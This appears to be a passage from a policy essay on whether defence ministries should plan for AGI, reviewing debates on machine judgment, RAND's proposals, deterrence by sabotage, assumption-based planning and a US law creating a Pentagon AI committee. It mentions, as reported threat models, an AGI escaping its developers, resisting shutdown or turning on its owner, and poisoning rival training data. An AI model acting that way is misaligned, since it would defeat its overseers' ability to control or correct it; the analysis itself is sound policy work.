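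Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes specify their judgment in advance. A government could fix the ratio in a standing order and let software apply it. They expect this to work in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. When goals are clear but data are poor, they fear a machine will attack the wrong target. When data are plentiful but judgments are difficult, as in much intelligence work, they want people to guide and check the machine. They leave strategy and command, where data are poor and judgments are difficult, mainly to people.

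They also expect enemies to adapt. If the enemy learns that the brigade's model classifies every halt near a river as preparation for an attack, he can halt a few trucks at one bridge and cross at another. The trick would be more effective because the model had been right before.

The distinction between prediction and judgment is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw. A model that had read the commander's orders and past decisions could predict the ratio she would choose, perhaps quite accurately. The choice would still be hers, because a government gave her the authority to make it and can hold her responsible. Lindsay has since quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". This is a reason to keep that authority with people, but it doesn't show that the model would predict badly.

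This affects how large a headquarters needs to be. One commander may need to keep the final decision while software does the work of the forty people who used to inform it. Goldfarb and Lindsay instead expect militaries to need more judgment from more people, including corporals who can assess both an AI's data and the local politics. They point out that earlier machines moved human labour to other parts of the decision cycle rather than eliminating it. But each of those machines took over only part of the cycle, whereas AGI could also do many of the new jobs it created.

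### Deduction, induction and abduction

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, argue that command requires abductive logic, whereas machine learning relies on inductive logic. They say that neither can substitute for the other, so more data and computing power will not solve the problem.

Deduction works out what must be true if the premises are true. OpenStax's *Types of Inferences*, a textbook chapter, explains that deduction can guarantee its conclusions because it depends on the structure of an argument. If a bridge cannot carry a vehicle of more than 50 tonnes, and every tank in the column weighs 60, then the tanks cannot safely cross. This conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is wrong, for instance because enemy engineers reinforced the bridge last week.

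Induction generalises from past cases. Suppose 20 enemy columns have halted near rivers this year. Sixteen then attacked, three had run out of fuel, and one was a decoy. When another column halts near a river, the staff may infer that it has about an 80 percent chance of attacking, provided it resembles the other 20.

Abduction starts with a puzzling fact and looks for the best explanation. A drone shows that the column's crews have lit campfires. Soldiers about to attack at night would normally show no light, so perhaps the column has run out of fuel and the crews are cold. Or perhaps the column is a decoy and the crews want the brigade to see them. A decoy makes sense only if another force is moving somewhere else, so the commander sends a drone to check the ford upstream.

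Part of this reasoning is arithmetic. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial chance of each explanation by the chance of seeing the fires if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new chances. The staff's guesses might look like this:

| Explanation | Chance before the fires | Chance of fires if true | Product | Chance after the fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
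| Preparing to attack | 80% | 2% | 0.016 | 18% |
| Out of fuel | 15% | 30% | 0.045 | 49% |
| Decoy | 5% | 60% | 0.030 | 33% |

One odd fact has turned a probable attack into the least likely of the three explanations. Any computer can do this sum, but it is harder to think of the decoy if the records contain none, notice that the fires matter, and estimate how likely a decoy force would be to light them. Hunter and Bowen identify a real difficulty, which engineers also recognised. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) described intelligence agencies' search for tools that could explain unusual troop movements while relying less on training data.

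But the fact that machine learning is inductive does not imply that the machine cannot reason abductively. How a system learns does not by itself show what it can do afterwards. A detective also learns from past cases, and she can still work out an explanation for a new one. Language models have learned from many texts in which people explain puzzling events, and they readily propose explanations for new ones. Their explanations may be poor, but judging that requires examining them.

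Barry and Wilcox, who adopt Hunter and Bowen's argument, describe abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". That is more demanding than finding the best explanation of some campfires. If the cause of the halt really is unknowable, even the commander can only guess at it.

Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle, but this argument has a similar problem. A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to run any computer program, so no algorithm can work out the winner from every position. War is surely no simpler. Yet people play *Magic* well without such an algorithm, and a machine could do the same. In war, commanders need good answers to specific questions in limited time, which does not require a method that works for every possible war.

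### Three claims that people run together

Writers on military AI often move between three claims without noticing:

- No machine can understand a situation, in principle.
- Current methods will not produce a machine that understands.
- Current systems fail in unfamiliar conditions.

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that strategists should take the first claim seriously. It draws on the AI researcher Mark Bishop, who relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, using a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. Readers outside find the answers fluent, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle thought that a computer running a program understands no more than that person does.

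Philosophers still disagree about this argument, but a defence planner may not need to settle it. Searle's Chinese room gives good answers, so if Searle is right, a machine could perform perfectly without understanding anything. His argument therefore cannot show that machines will perform badly. An enemy machine that correctly interpreted every halted column would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing.

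Bishop therefore needs a further premise, that performing well across many fields requires understanding. He argues that machines without it will not transfer knowledge smoothly from one domain to another, and will always be prone to egregious errors. The essay concludes from this that AI would remain narrow, which is hard to defend now that general-purpose models can do such a wide range of tasks. Bishop could still be right about the errors. If he is, a ministry should permanently keep people in jobs that require interpretation, and need not expect a rival to do without them. If machines lack only the inner experience of understanding, his view affects who should be held responsible for a decision to kill, but not how many analysts an army needs.

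The claim about current methods applies only until those methods change. Dreyfus made a version of it about the rule-based programs of 1965, but allowed that a different kind of machine might succeed. Hunter and Bowen make one about machine learning. In a footnote, they dismiss general AI as science fiction with no known research programme that could lead to it. They cite a book by Erik Larson, which is weak support for a claim about the coming decades. Even if they are right about machine learning, a ministry that relied on their claim to design a force for 2045 would also have to assume that nobody will find a better method in nineteen years. Barry and Wilcox do not assume this, and want the US Army to invest in hybrid systems that combine generative models with explicit symbolic reasoning. The claim is therefore a reason for planners to keep watching for new methods and to avoid building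 a headquarters around today's models.

The third claim has the best evidence. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes a vision system that classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. An amateur beat a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones in a large loop. Marines got past a military detector of human movement by doing somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. These cases all date from 2023 or earlier. Engineers can usually fix a particular weakness once they know about it, but in war the enemy is looking for new ones.

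Failures like these justify rigorous testing and human checks now, but they are weak evidence about what machines will be able to do in 2045, as are language models' errors in military tasks. Anyone who cites the marines under boxes to argue that command must always remain with humans has to show that the weakness is inherent in the method and that no other method could remove it.

### Judging machines by their results

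In *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, reject the idea that human intuition has an inherent advantage. They follow McCarthy, who helped formulate the frame problem, in judging AI by how well it helps people reach their goals rather than by whether it works as people do. On this view, if a machine regularly explains halted columns better than colonels can, planners have no separate question to answer about whether it understands the halts.

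Gerras and Hill also doubt that commanders are good at reading context. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a new fire to ones they remember, usually with good results. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, found that crude statistical formulas matched or beat the predictions of clinical experts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by arguing that experts develop reliable intuition when their surroundings are predictable, they can practise repeatedly, and they soon learn whether they were right. War seldom offers any of these conditions. Few officers see enough halted columns to get better at reading them, and an officer who misreads one may be killed before learning from the mistake.

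This is a serious problem for Cummings's ranking, in which people have their greatest advantage where uncertainty is highest, but it does not show that machines would do better there. Meehl's formulas drew on records of earlier patients' outcomes, and a military machine needs comparable records. Gerras and Hill reply that newer systems can learn from very few examples and survive their mistakes. But a model can learn a new task from three examples partly because it has already learned a lot about similar tasks, and an enemy's new tactics may resemble nothing in the model's training data. Gerras and Hill claim only that human superiority is a theory to test. They worry that if the United States treats this theory as fact, it will not develop the machines that could disprove it, while a rival might.

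Critics often describe large models as systems that merely continue text. Many researchers reply that the best way to continue text about the world is to form some working model of it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

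Internal models of this kind can be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implicit in them contained streets that do not exist, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers added detours. A staff that had tested such a model only without detours would have thought it understood the city. Both experiments used small models built for one task, so they show only that training can produce an internal model of the world, and that good answers do not prove the internal model is sound.

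People's internal models are flawed too. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy’s Complaint* cites the novelist's picture of officers who wander through gun smoke and later make up stories about what happened, which others mistake for reliable testimony. A machine would learn about halted columns partly from such stories.

An assessment of an enemy's intentions is also harder to judge by results than an identification of his vehicles. Staff can check whether a truck recogniser found the trucks, but, as *From Reliability to Fit* points out, an assessment of enemy intent may remain open to dispute after the event. A plan may fail although it was the best one available, or succeed by coincidence. If the commander blows up the bridge and no attack comes, she may never learn whether she deterred one or stranded the civilians for nothing.

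Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, open with a scene that leaves out this uncertainty. An armoured column halts three kilometres from a Ukrainian intelligence officer. Software flags the site as a possible staging point for artillery, and the officer requests a strike without looking at the full data. Matei and Reed present this as a model of efficient command. The software has generated the explanation and the officer has supplied the judgment, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but nobody asks what else the halt could mean.

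A ministry could test both sides of the argument on past cases in which an army halted and captured orders later showed why. It would give officers and machines only the reports available at the time, and ask each to explain the halt and estimate how likely that explanation is to be correct. It would need to use cases that were not in the machines' training data.

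## The case for planning on AGI

Defence writers who want ministries to plan on AGI all think it could arrive within the service life of weapons now on order, and that a government that waits for proof will have too little time to react. They disagree about what the plan should contain. The most cautious ask governments to work out now what they would do if AGI appeared. Bolder writers want the United States to build it before China does, while one US Navy engineer would rather spend the money on factories and test ranges.

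### A million programmers at the touch of a button

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out the cautious version of this case in a February 2025 paper. The next month, in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Rounds, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. An attacker with such a model could search every program an enemy uses for flaws at the same time. A defender could use the same model to write repairs just as quickly, but would still have to install them on every machine.

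Mitre then named five problems. One is that AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. A country that need not fear retaliation is harder to deter, and it has a reason to attack soon, before the victim finds and fixes its weaknesses.

AGI might also shift the balance of power without any single weapon. Mitre points to the contests between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. For example, an army that survives by hiding its launchers loses that protection if software can pick them out of millions of images. In these contests, Mitre expects adoption to matter more than being first to a breakthrough. He cites an earlier book by Michael Horowitz, who, with Lauren Kahn, now argues against a rush to build AGI.

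AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of building a dangerous weapon to people who want one but lack the training. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but he thinks AI agents that carry out tasks may make the building easier too. An AGI could also become a threat itself. If it programmed well enough to escape from its developers' computers, it might pursue goals they never intended and resist being switched off, because that would stop it from reaching those goals.

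The last problem could arise even if AGI is never built, because a government that mistakenly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may attack while it still can.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk in which Mitre stressed that efforts to solve one problem can worsen another. For instance, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first gives its rivals more reason to strike and its own engineers less time to check that they can control the system.

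Mitre calls AGI "plausible" and its pace uncertain. He gives no dates but asks the government to plan for it. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre (2025) wanted officials to understand a technology that companies are developing outside government, and to experiment with military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon. He also wanted plans for cases such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. RAND has since run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response. A ministry could do all of this without adding or cutting battalions.

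In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd also accept that the threshold to AGI may be unknowable, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. But Mitre and Predd think this doesn't matter much, because increasingly advanced AI would transform militaries whether or not it crosses that threshold.

### Proposals to build AGI first

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, wanted to go much further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. As MeriTalk reported, the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Jon Lindsay all but rules out this kind of AGI before the 2040s.

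The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* accused the commission of relying on "threadbare evidence". The commission also needed to show that public money would produce something companies would not have built anyway. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud companies were spending several times as much on AI computing in 2025. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion, so a state project would have to add something other than money.

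The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel in its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It argued that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and that a country can try more than one approach. One programme would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general. The military could get permits and build there quickly, and the government would have its own access to AGI instead of depending on a company's. The think tank also wanted a national infrastructure bank to lend for data centres, and options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems.

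Access and speed of construction are real advantages, and they would be useful for running any large model. The memo's case for urgency is much weaker. It states that "the next level of AGI" should arrive in 2025, and supports this with a blog post by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and an article by the think tank's own president. Because the memo divides AGI into levels, the prediction could come true without any system matching human experts at most tasks.

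### Why a race might provoke an attack

Two months later, Schmidt co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence in the researchers' sense and want governments to plan for it, but they oppose any attempt by one country to monopolise it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors ask how China would see an American superintelligence project in the desert, full of chips and visible to satellites. If the United States succeeded and kept control of its superintelligence, China would be at America's mercy. If the United States lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Either prospect would give China a reason to stop the project early, and it could do so fairly easily. It could bribe an insider to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at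 the data centre. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it will deter any government that understands it from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

For a defence ministry, this means quite different spending from a moonshot. Hendrycks and colleagues would pay for spies who can follow rival AI projects, cyber units that can disrupt them, and data centres far from cities. They would also secure the supply of drones and computer chips, and bring AI into command systems but require explicit human approval for the more severe or escalatory attacks.

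The comparison with nuclear deterrence makes deterrence by sabotage look more reliable than it is. A government would recognize a nuclear explosion, but it could mistake sabotage of a training run for an ordinary fault, and it cannot credibly threaten to punish an attack it may never notice. Governments would also have to agree on which AI projects are dangerous enough to sabotage, which is difficult because AGI has no visible threshold. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that also prefers deterrence to racing, raises the problem that AI projects could become very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, and any crisis over AI could turn into a war.

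The temptation to attack may depend on how abruptly AI improves. In a simple two-country case, Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits come gradually, the country behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if a small lead suddenly brings decisive power, attacking may seem the less harmful choice.

People who take AGI seriously also disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that competitors in a hurry skip safety checks, as he says AI companies already do. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but a government that expects to gain a decisive weapon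 has a strong reason to hide its progress.

### War that people cannot follow

Ben Zweibelson makes the most dramatic case in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*. He expects AGI within a decade, though he uses the term for what most researchers would call superintelligence. He argues that AGI would be the first weapon that could change its own purpose and turn on its owner, whereas a nuclear bomb does only what its builders designed it to do.

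Zweibelson calls the resulting conflict "phantasmal war", in which an AGI would attack a society's shared sense of what is real with forged news, collapsing markets and untraceable cyberattacks. Soldiers would stay in their barracks because they no longer knew whom to believe, and the losing side might never learn that it had lost. In his opening scenario, American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other in 2030, and people return overnight to seventeenth-century technology.

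He suggests that an American lead over China of three to six months might be too short to both exploit AGI and make it safe, but that one or two years could be enough. To protect the lead, he wants export controls on chips and much tighter security at laboratories.

The rest of his argument is hard to plan around. If people could not detect or understand such a war, no ministry could train a unit to fight it, and no exercise could show whether the preparations worked. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls this reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything physics permits, every defence fails by definition. Fearon adds that racing to build AGI would then make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

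### Testing the argument for urgency

The more urgent proposals depend on a chain of claims. AI is improving quickly, and it may soon speed up the research that improves it. The first country to build AGI could gain a lead that rivals cannot overcome, and those rivals could not rebuild their forces in time. If all of this is true, a ministry has to prepare before anyone can prove AGI is coming.

#### Rapid progress

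After 2026, there is little doubt that AI is improving quickly, but it is less clear that progress will be equally quick on every military task. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. They admit that progress has so far been greatest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics and science. Assessments of an enemy's intentions seldom have such answers, so developers have much less to train on.

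#### AI that speeds up AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how AI might accelerate its own development. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a model that did world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, the copies would match a million researchers in hours of work. They assume overall progress would speed up far less, but note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

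A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve even with a million researchers, because much research consists of waiting for results. If AI makes a share *p* of the work almost instantaneous and leaves the rest at its old pace, research goes about 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up requires *p* to be about 0.9. If training runs and other experiments take up half of the time, research goes only twice as fast, however many copies of the AI are thinking about the results.

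Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give a reason to think that experiments are a serious constraint. They report that leading companies spend far more on computing than on researchers, and call computing power the dominant factor in AI performance. Clever researchers, human or artificial, can design experiments that need less computing power, so the constraint could loosen. But a planner should not assume that ten thousand tireless AI researchers will produce superintelligence within months.

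In the same paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a government or company that ran AI self-improvement at full speed would probably lose control of it. A ministry that plans on rapid self-improvement therefore has no good reason to assume that the resulting system would follow its orders.

#### A decisive lead

Critics object most strongly to the claim that a lead would be decisive, because its supporters often name a weapon without explaining how AGI would produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that makes the oceans transparent, AI that locates every mobile nuclear launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They say hardly anything about which sensors would supply the data or who would build the interceptors.

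Pruet and colleagues outline one way AI could make submarines easier to detect. AI might help chemists find materials that are superconducting at higher temperatures. Engineers could use these to build very sensitive magnetic detectors that work outside a laboratory, and a navy could spread the detectors across the sea to pick up steel hulls. Each step is uncertain, and the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough in the materials. But planners can at least track progress on each step, which they can't do for a powerful future weapon that nobody has specified.

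Fearon doubts that any such weapon would let one nuclear power disarm another. Suppose a country hides 100 nuclear launchers, and an attacker with excellent AI has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of destroying them all. That leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one survives and could destroy a city. The attacker could not test the 99 percent estimate by rehearsing the operation, and the defender could add decoys or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

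A cyberattack on the command network might disable all 100 launchers at once, and then the chances would not be independent. Fearon expects governments to respond by isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks. He also thinks such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

This argument applies only to countries with a secure nuclear force. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or disputed territory from a state that has them. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, and a rival's lead in AGI could be decisive against them even if it fell well short of producing superweapons. Even nuclear powers have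 to consider what their rivals believe because, as Karl Mueller argues in the same volume, a leader who wrongly fears that an enemy can disarm him may attack first.

Another objection is that better technology seldom decides wars by itself. Governments usually fight for limited aims and commit only part of their strength. American forces in Afghanistan had far better technology of every kind than the Taliban, yet they left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. AGI might have found more of the enemy, but it could not have made the war matter more to American voters. Supporters of planning on AGI can reply that ministries buy their most expensive weapons for rare wars against strong opponents, in which defeat would be catastrophic.

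#### Forces that take too long to rebuild

The US Navy's plan for its new missile submarines shows why slow replacement of equipment worries people. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, undersea sensing would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. It would be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

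The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast. Scientific knowledge alone would also not threaten submarines, because a rival that discovered how to detect them would still have to manufacture the detectors and place them across the oceans. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about missile defence, which a country could build only as fast as its industry allowed, even if superintelligence supplied the design. If the leader needs ten years to build the new weapon, its rivals have much of that time to respond. An attack using only software involves no such delay, so the case for preparing early is much stronger for computer networks than for ships.

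Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes purchases to address these delays. In a Modern War Institute article, he argues that once AGI makes intelligence plentiful, the scarce resources will be laboratories, test ranges, factories and links to the battlefield. An AGI could design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test-fire it and set up a production line. Pilots' reports during the Second World War led engineers to give the P-51 Mustang a new engine, and Lavelle wants satellite links that would bring an AGI the same kind of information within seconds. He would also order steady quantities of cheap, short-lived weapons so that manufacturers maintain production lines that can switch between designs.

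This is the easiest of the proposals to defend, because most of these purchases would be worthwhile even without AGI. A factory that can switch between drone designs is useful in any long war. The main exception is his suggestion that programme offices move money from maintenance to production. If the new designs never came, the force would have neglected the equipment it still depended on.

### Narrow systems as a bet

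General-purpose AI may be worth planning for even if no race or superweapon materialises. Pruet and colleagues say the line between narrow AI and general models is blurring "as specialized functions yield to more general systems". They also observe that the leading models' abilities have tended to improve together, so a model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at programming and writing too.

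Suppose a ministry buys separate systems to translate intercepts, recognise vehicles and plan supply convoys, each from a different contractor on a fifteen-year contract. Its rival uses one general model for all three jobs. When a better model comes out, the rival switches to it and improves at all three at once, while the ministry has to negotiate each upgrade separately. The ministry has in effect bet that general models will not catch up with its narrow systems before the contracts end, even though it may have chosen those systems out of caution.

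OpenAI earns money from general models, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the paper offers no military evidence that general models are taking over specialised functions. The claim is clearly right for language but much less convincing for a drone in its final seconds of flight, which needs software that fits on a small chip, reacts in milliseconds and works when the enemy has jammed every link to a data centre. Engineers can also test a system with one job more thoroughly than a model that accepts any request. Pruet and colleagues leave late-phase targeting out of their study, and they concede that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

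General models may also change how engineers build narrow systems without replacing those systems. A general model can label the photographs used to train a vehicle recogniser and write much of its code, while the finished recogniser still runs on a drone. In that case a ministry would need both kinds of system, and would mainly regret a contract that tied it to one version of either.

The argument is about how many kinds of task general models can do, not how well they do them. A ministry can therefore accept everything OpenAI says about narrow systems and still refuse to plan on AGI. Such a ministry would insist on the right to change models every year and would keep recruiting staff officers.

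## The case for treating AGI as a contingency

Supporters of the middle position in the dispute want ministries to prepare for AGI as one of several possible futures, without assuming that it will arrive or ruling it out. They want ministries to hedge throughout their defence plans, taking limited actions now to reduce their losses if an assumption proves wrong. A ministry hedges in this way when it reserves the right to change AI models every year and keeps recruiting staff officers.

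In practice, treating AGI as a contingency is close to the cautious case for planning on it. Supporters of either view could use Jim Mitre's exercises and response plans. They would differ over decisions such as how many analysts a ministry should recruit or which satellites it should order. Those who plan on AGI may change these decisions because they expect it by a certain date, while those who treat it as a contingency would change them only when evidence arrives, and pay to keep the choice open until then.

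### Assumption-based planning

The method behind this position comes from RAND, where James Dewar and colleagues developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. They described it in a 1993 report, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Dewar started with an existing plan and asked what had to be true for it to work, whereas long-range planners often start with a forecast.

Suppose an army plans to ship a brigade to war through one allied port. The planners list what the plan depends on, including things nobody wrote down, such as the ally's permission to land. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly if it were false. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the plan's lifetime. The ally's permission is important because the plan relies on a single port, and it is vulnerable because an election could bring in a government that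 refuses.

For an assumption like this, planners choose signposts, which are observable events that show it failing or coming true, such as a party that opposes foreign troops taking the lead in the polls. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. For example, the army could pay to modernise the port in return for a treaty. Finally, they choose hedges in case the assumption fails, such as surveying a second port in another country.

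Dewar's method does not require planners to agree on how likely AGI is, which is useful because experts' estimates of its arrival range from next year to practically never. Planners still have to judge what is plausible, and a general who thinks AGI is impossible will exclude it. But he then has to defend the claim that AGI cannot plausibly arrive within the plan's lifetime, which is harder than defending the claim that it probably won't.

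### "No adversary will field AGI before 2035"

Many current defence plans assume, without saying so, that AGI will not arrive. Planners first have to reword this assumption, because as it stands nobody could tell whether it had failed. A usable version might be that before 2035 no adversary's forces will have software that can do most of the work of expert programmers, analysts and staff officers with little supervision.

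Planners find out where the assumption matters by supposing it is false and reviewing the plan. The runway resurfacing programme stays the same. The plan to fix military software flaws within 30 days of finding them looks much worse, because an adversary with a million artificial programmers could find and exploit the flaws first. The plan to hide missile launchers among decoys may also fail, depending on how good the adversary's satellites are.

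The assumption could fail if a rival built such a system or stole one by copying a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. A thief would need computers to run the model but would not have to repeat the much larger effort of developing it. Planners who watch only for the rival's own training runs could therefore miss the theft.

The table lists signposts a ministry might choose, with invented thresholds. Each signpost has a decision attached, because otherwise staff could report the event without changing anything.

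| Signpost | What it would suggest | Decision attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites find an unannounced data centre with a gigawatt of power and cooling | The rival may be training or running advanced AI in secret | Review the 2035 date within a month |
| The rival's new models match the best American ones on the ministry's secret tests, twice in a row | The rival has closed the gap in capability | Expand the team that repairs military software |
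| Investigators confirm that the rival copied a leading model's weights | The rival may have skipped years of development | Treat the assumption as false for computer networks |
| The rival's army runs a large exercise with half its usual staff officers | The rival has adopted the software as well as acquired it | Reconsider the size of one's own headquarters |

Shaping actions include helping AI companies protect their weights and restricting exports of advanced chips. Neither can guarantee that the assumption will hold, so the ministry also needs hedges. It could cut the launchers' command network off from outside systems, rehearse running a headquarters by radio and paper, and test its decoys every year against the best image model on the market. The decoy test is also a signpost, because if a commercial model can pick out the launchers, a rival probably could too.

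How much to hedge depends on how much warning the signposts give. Suppose a ministry would need 36 months to recruit and train 500 people to repair software continuously, and its signposts would appear 18 months before the threat. If it waits for a signpost, it will be 18 months late. If it hedges by keeping 50 trained people and a tested plan for expansion, it might grow the team to 500 in 15 months, which would let it wait for a signpost.

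### Section 1535

US law comes close to treating AGI as a contingency. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which AGORA dates to 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest official, co-chairs it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence; the comptroller, who manages the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer.

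The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and a strategy for adopting them. It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries might do with AI, study how advanced AI would affect commanders in the field, and develop defenses against an enemy who has such systems. It must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public, and its legal basis expires on 31 December 2027.

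Senator Rounds's bill, S. 2604 in the U.S. Senate, would have created a committee with the same chairs, deadlines and expiry date as the act did, and nearly identical members. The committee's purpose changed considerably between the bill and the act.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
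| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Study of technology | Its "current trajectory" | Forecasts "across multiple time horizons" |
| Study of adversaries | Their progress "towards the goal" of AGI | Their "possible" paths in AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy | Adoption of AGI, with options such as loans and purchase commitments | "Risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight, with broad resource needs |
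| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Technical guardrails as well, and people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least every three months |

Rounds's bill treated AGI as a technology that adversaries were moving toward and the Pentagon would adopt. Section 1535 allows for several paths and several dates, as a contingency planner would. The committee's new name fits that approach, though DefenseScoop's headline when the compromise bill appeared, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, still referred to AGI.

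Part of the change may have come from the House. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both chambers' versions, the final text draws on Section 1626 of the Senate's bill and Section 235 of the House's. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, Representative John Moolenaar had proposed an initiative to study "advanced artificial intelligence" and competition with China. He wanted it in the part of the bill that contains Section 235, so it is probably the origin of that section.

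The act's phrase "more advanced than any existing" system describes something different every few months, so the committee will always have something to study, but the wording gives it no way to tell when a particular assumption has failed. In Dewar's terms, Section 1535 calls for forecasts and for defensive options, which could become hedges, but not for signposts.

### Senator Banks's letter

On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, suggesting topics for the committee to study. The letter appears in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

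Banks said that many experts expect AI to soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. Nobody knows whether this will happen quickly or slowly, so "it is wise for the Department to prepare for a variety of possibilities." He also pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before. That surprise is a good reason to improve intelligence on Chinese AI, even for someone who thinks AGI is decades away.

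He asked how well the Pentagon can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, and how large it thinks the gap between the two countries is. He also asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side a lasting lead, and how anyone would detect that China was close to it. He suggested looking for secret data centres by tracking power, cooling, chip flows and patterns in facility design, and asked how China might hide these signs. If China can hide them, intelligence staff who find no suspicious data centre can't tell whether none exists or they are looking for the wrong kind of building.

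False alarms are also dangerous, because a badly chosen signpost could help provoke the mistaken attack that Mitre warned about. Ministries can reduce this risk by using signposts to trigger only defensive measures, such as isolating a network or enlarging a repair team.

### Whether the committee exists

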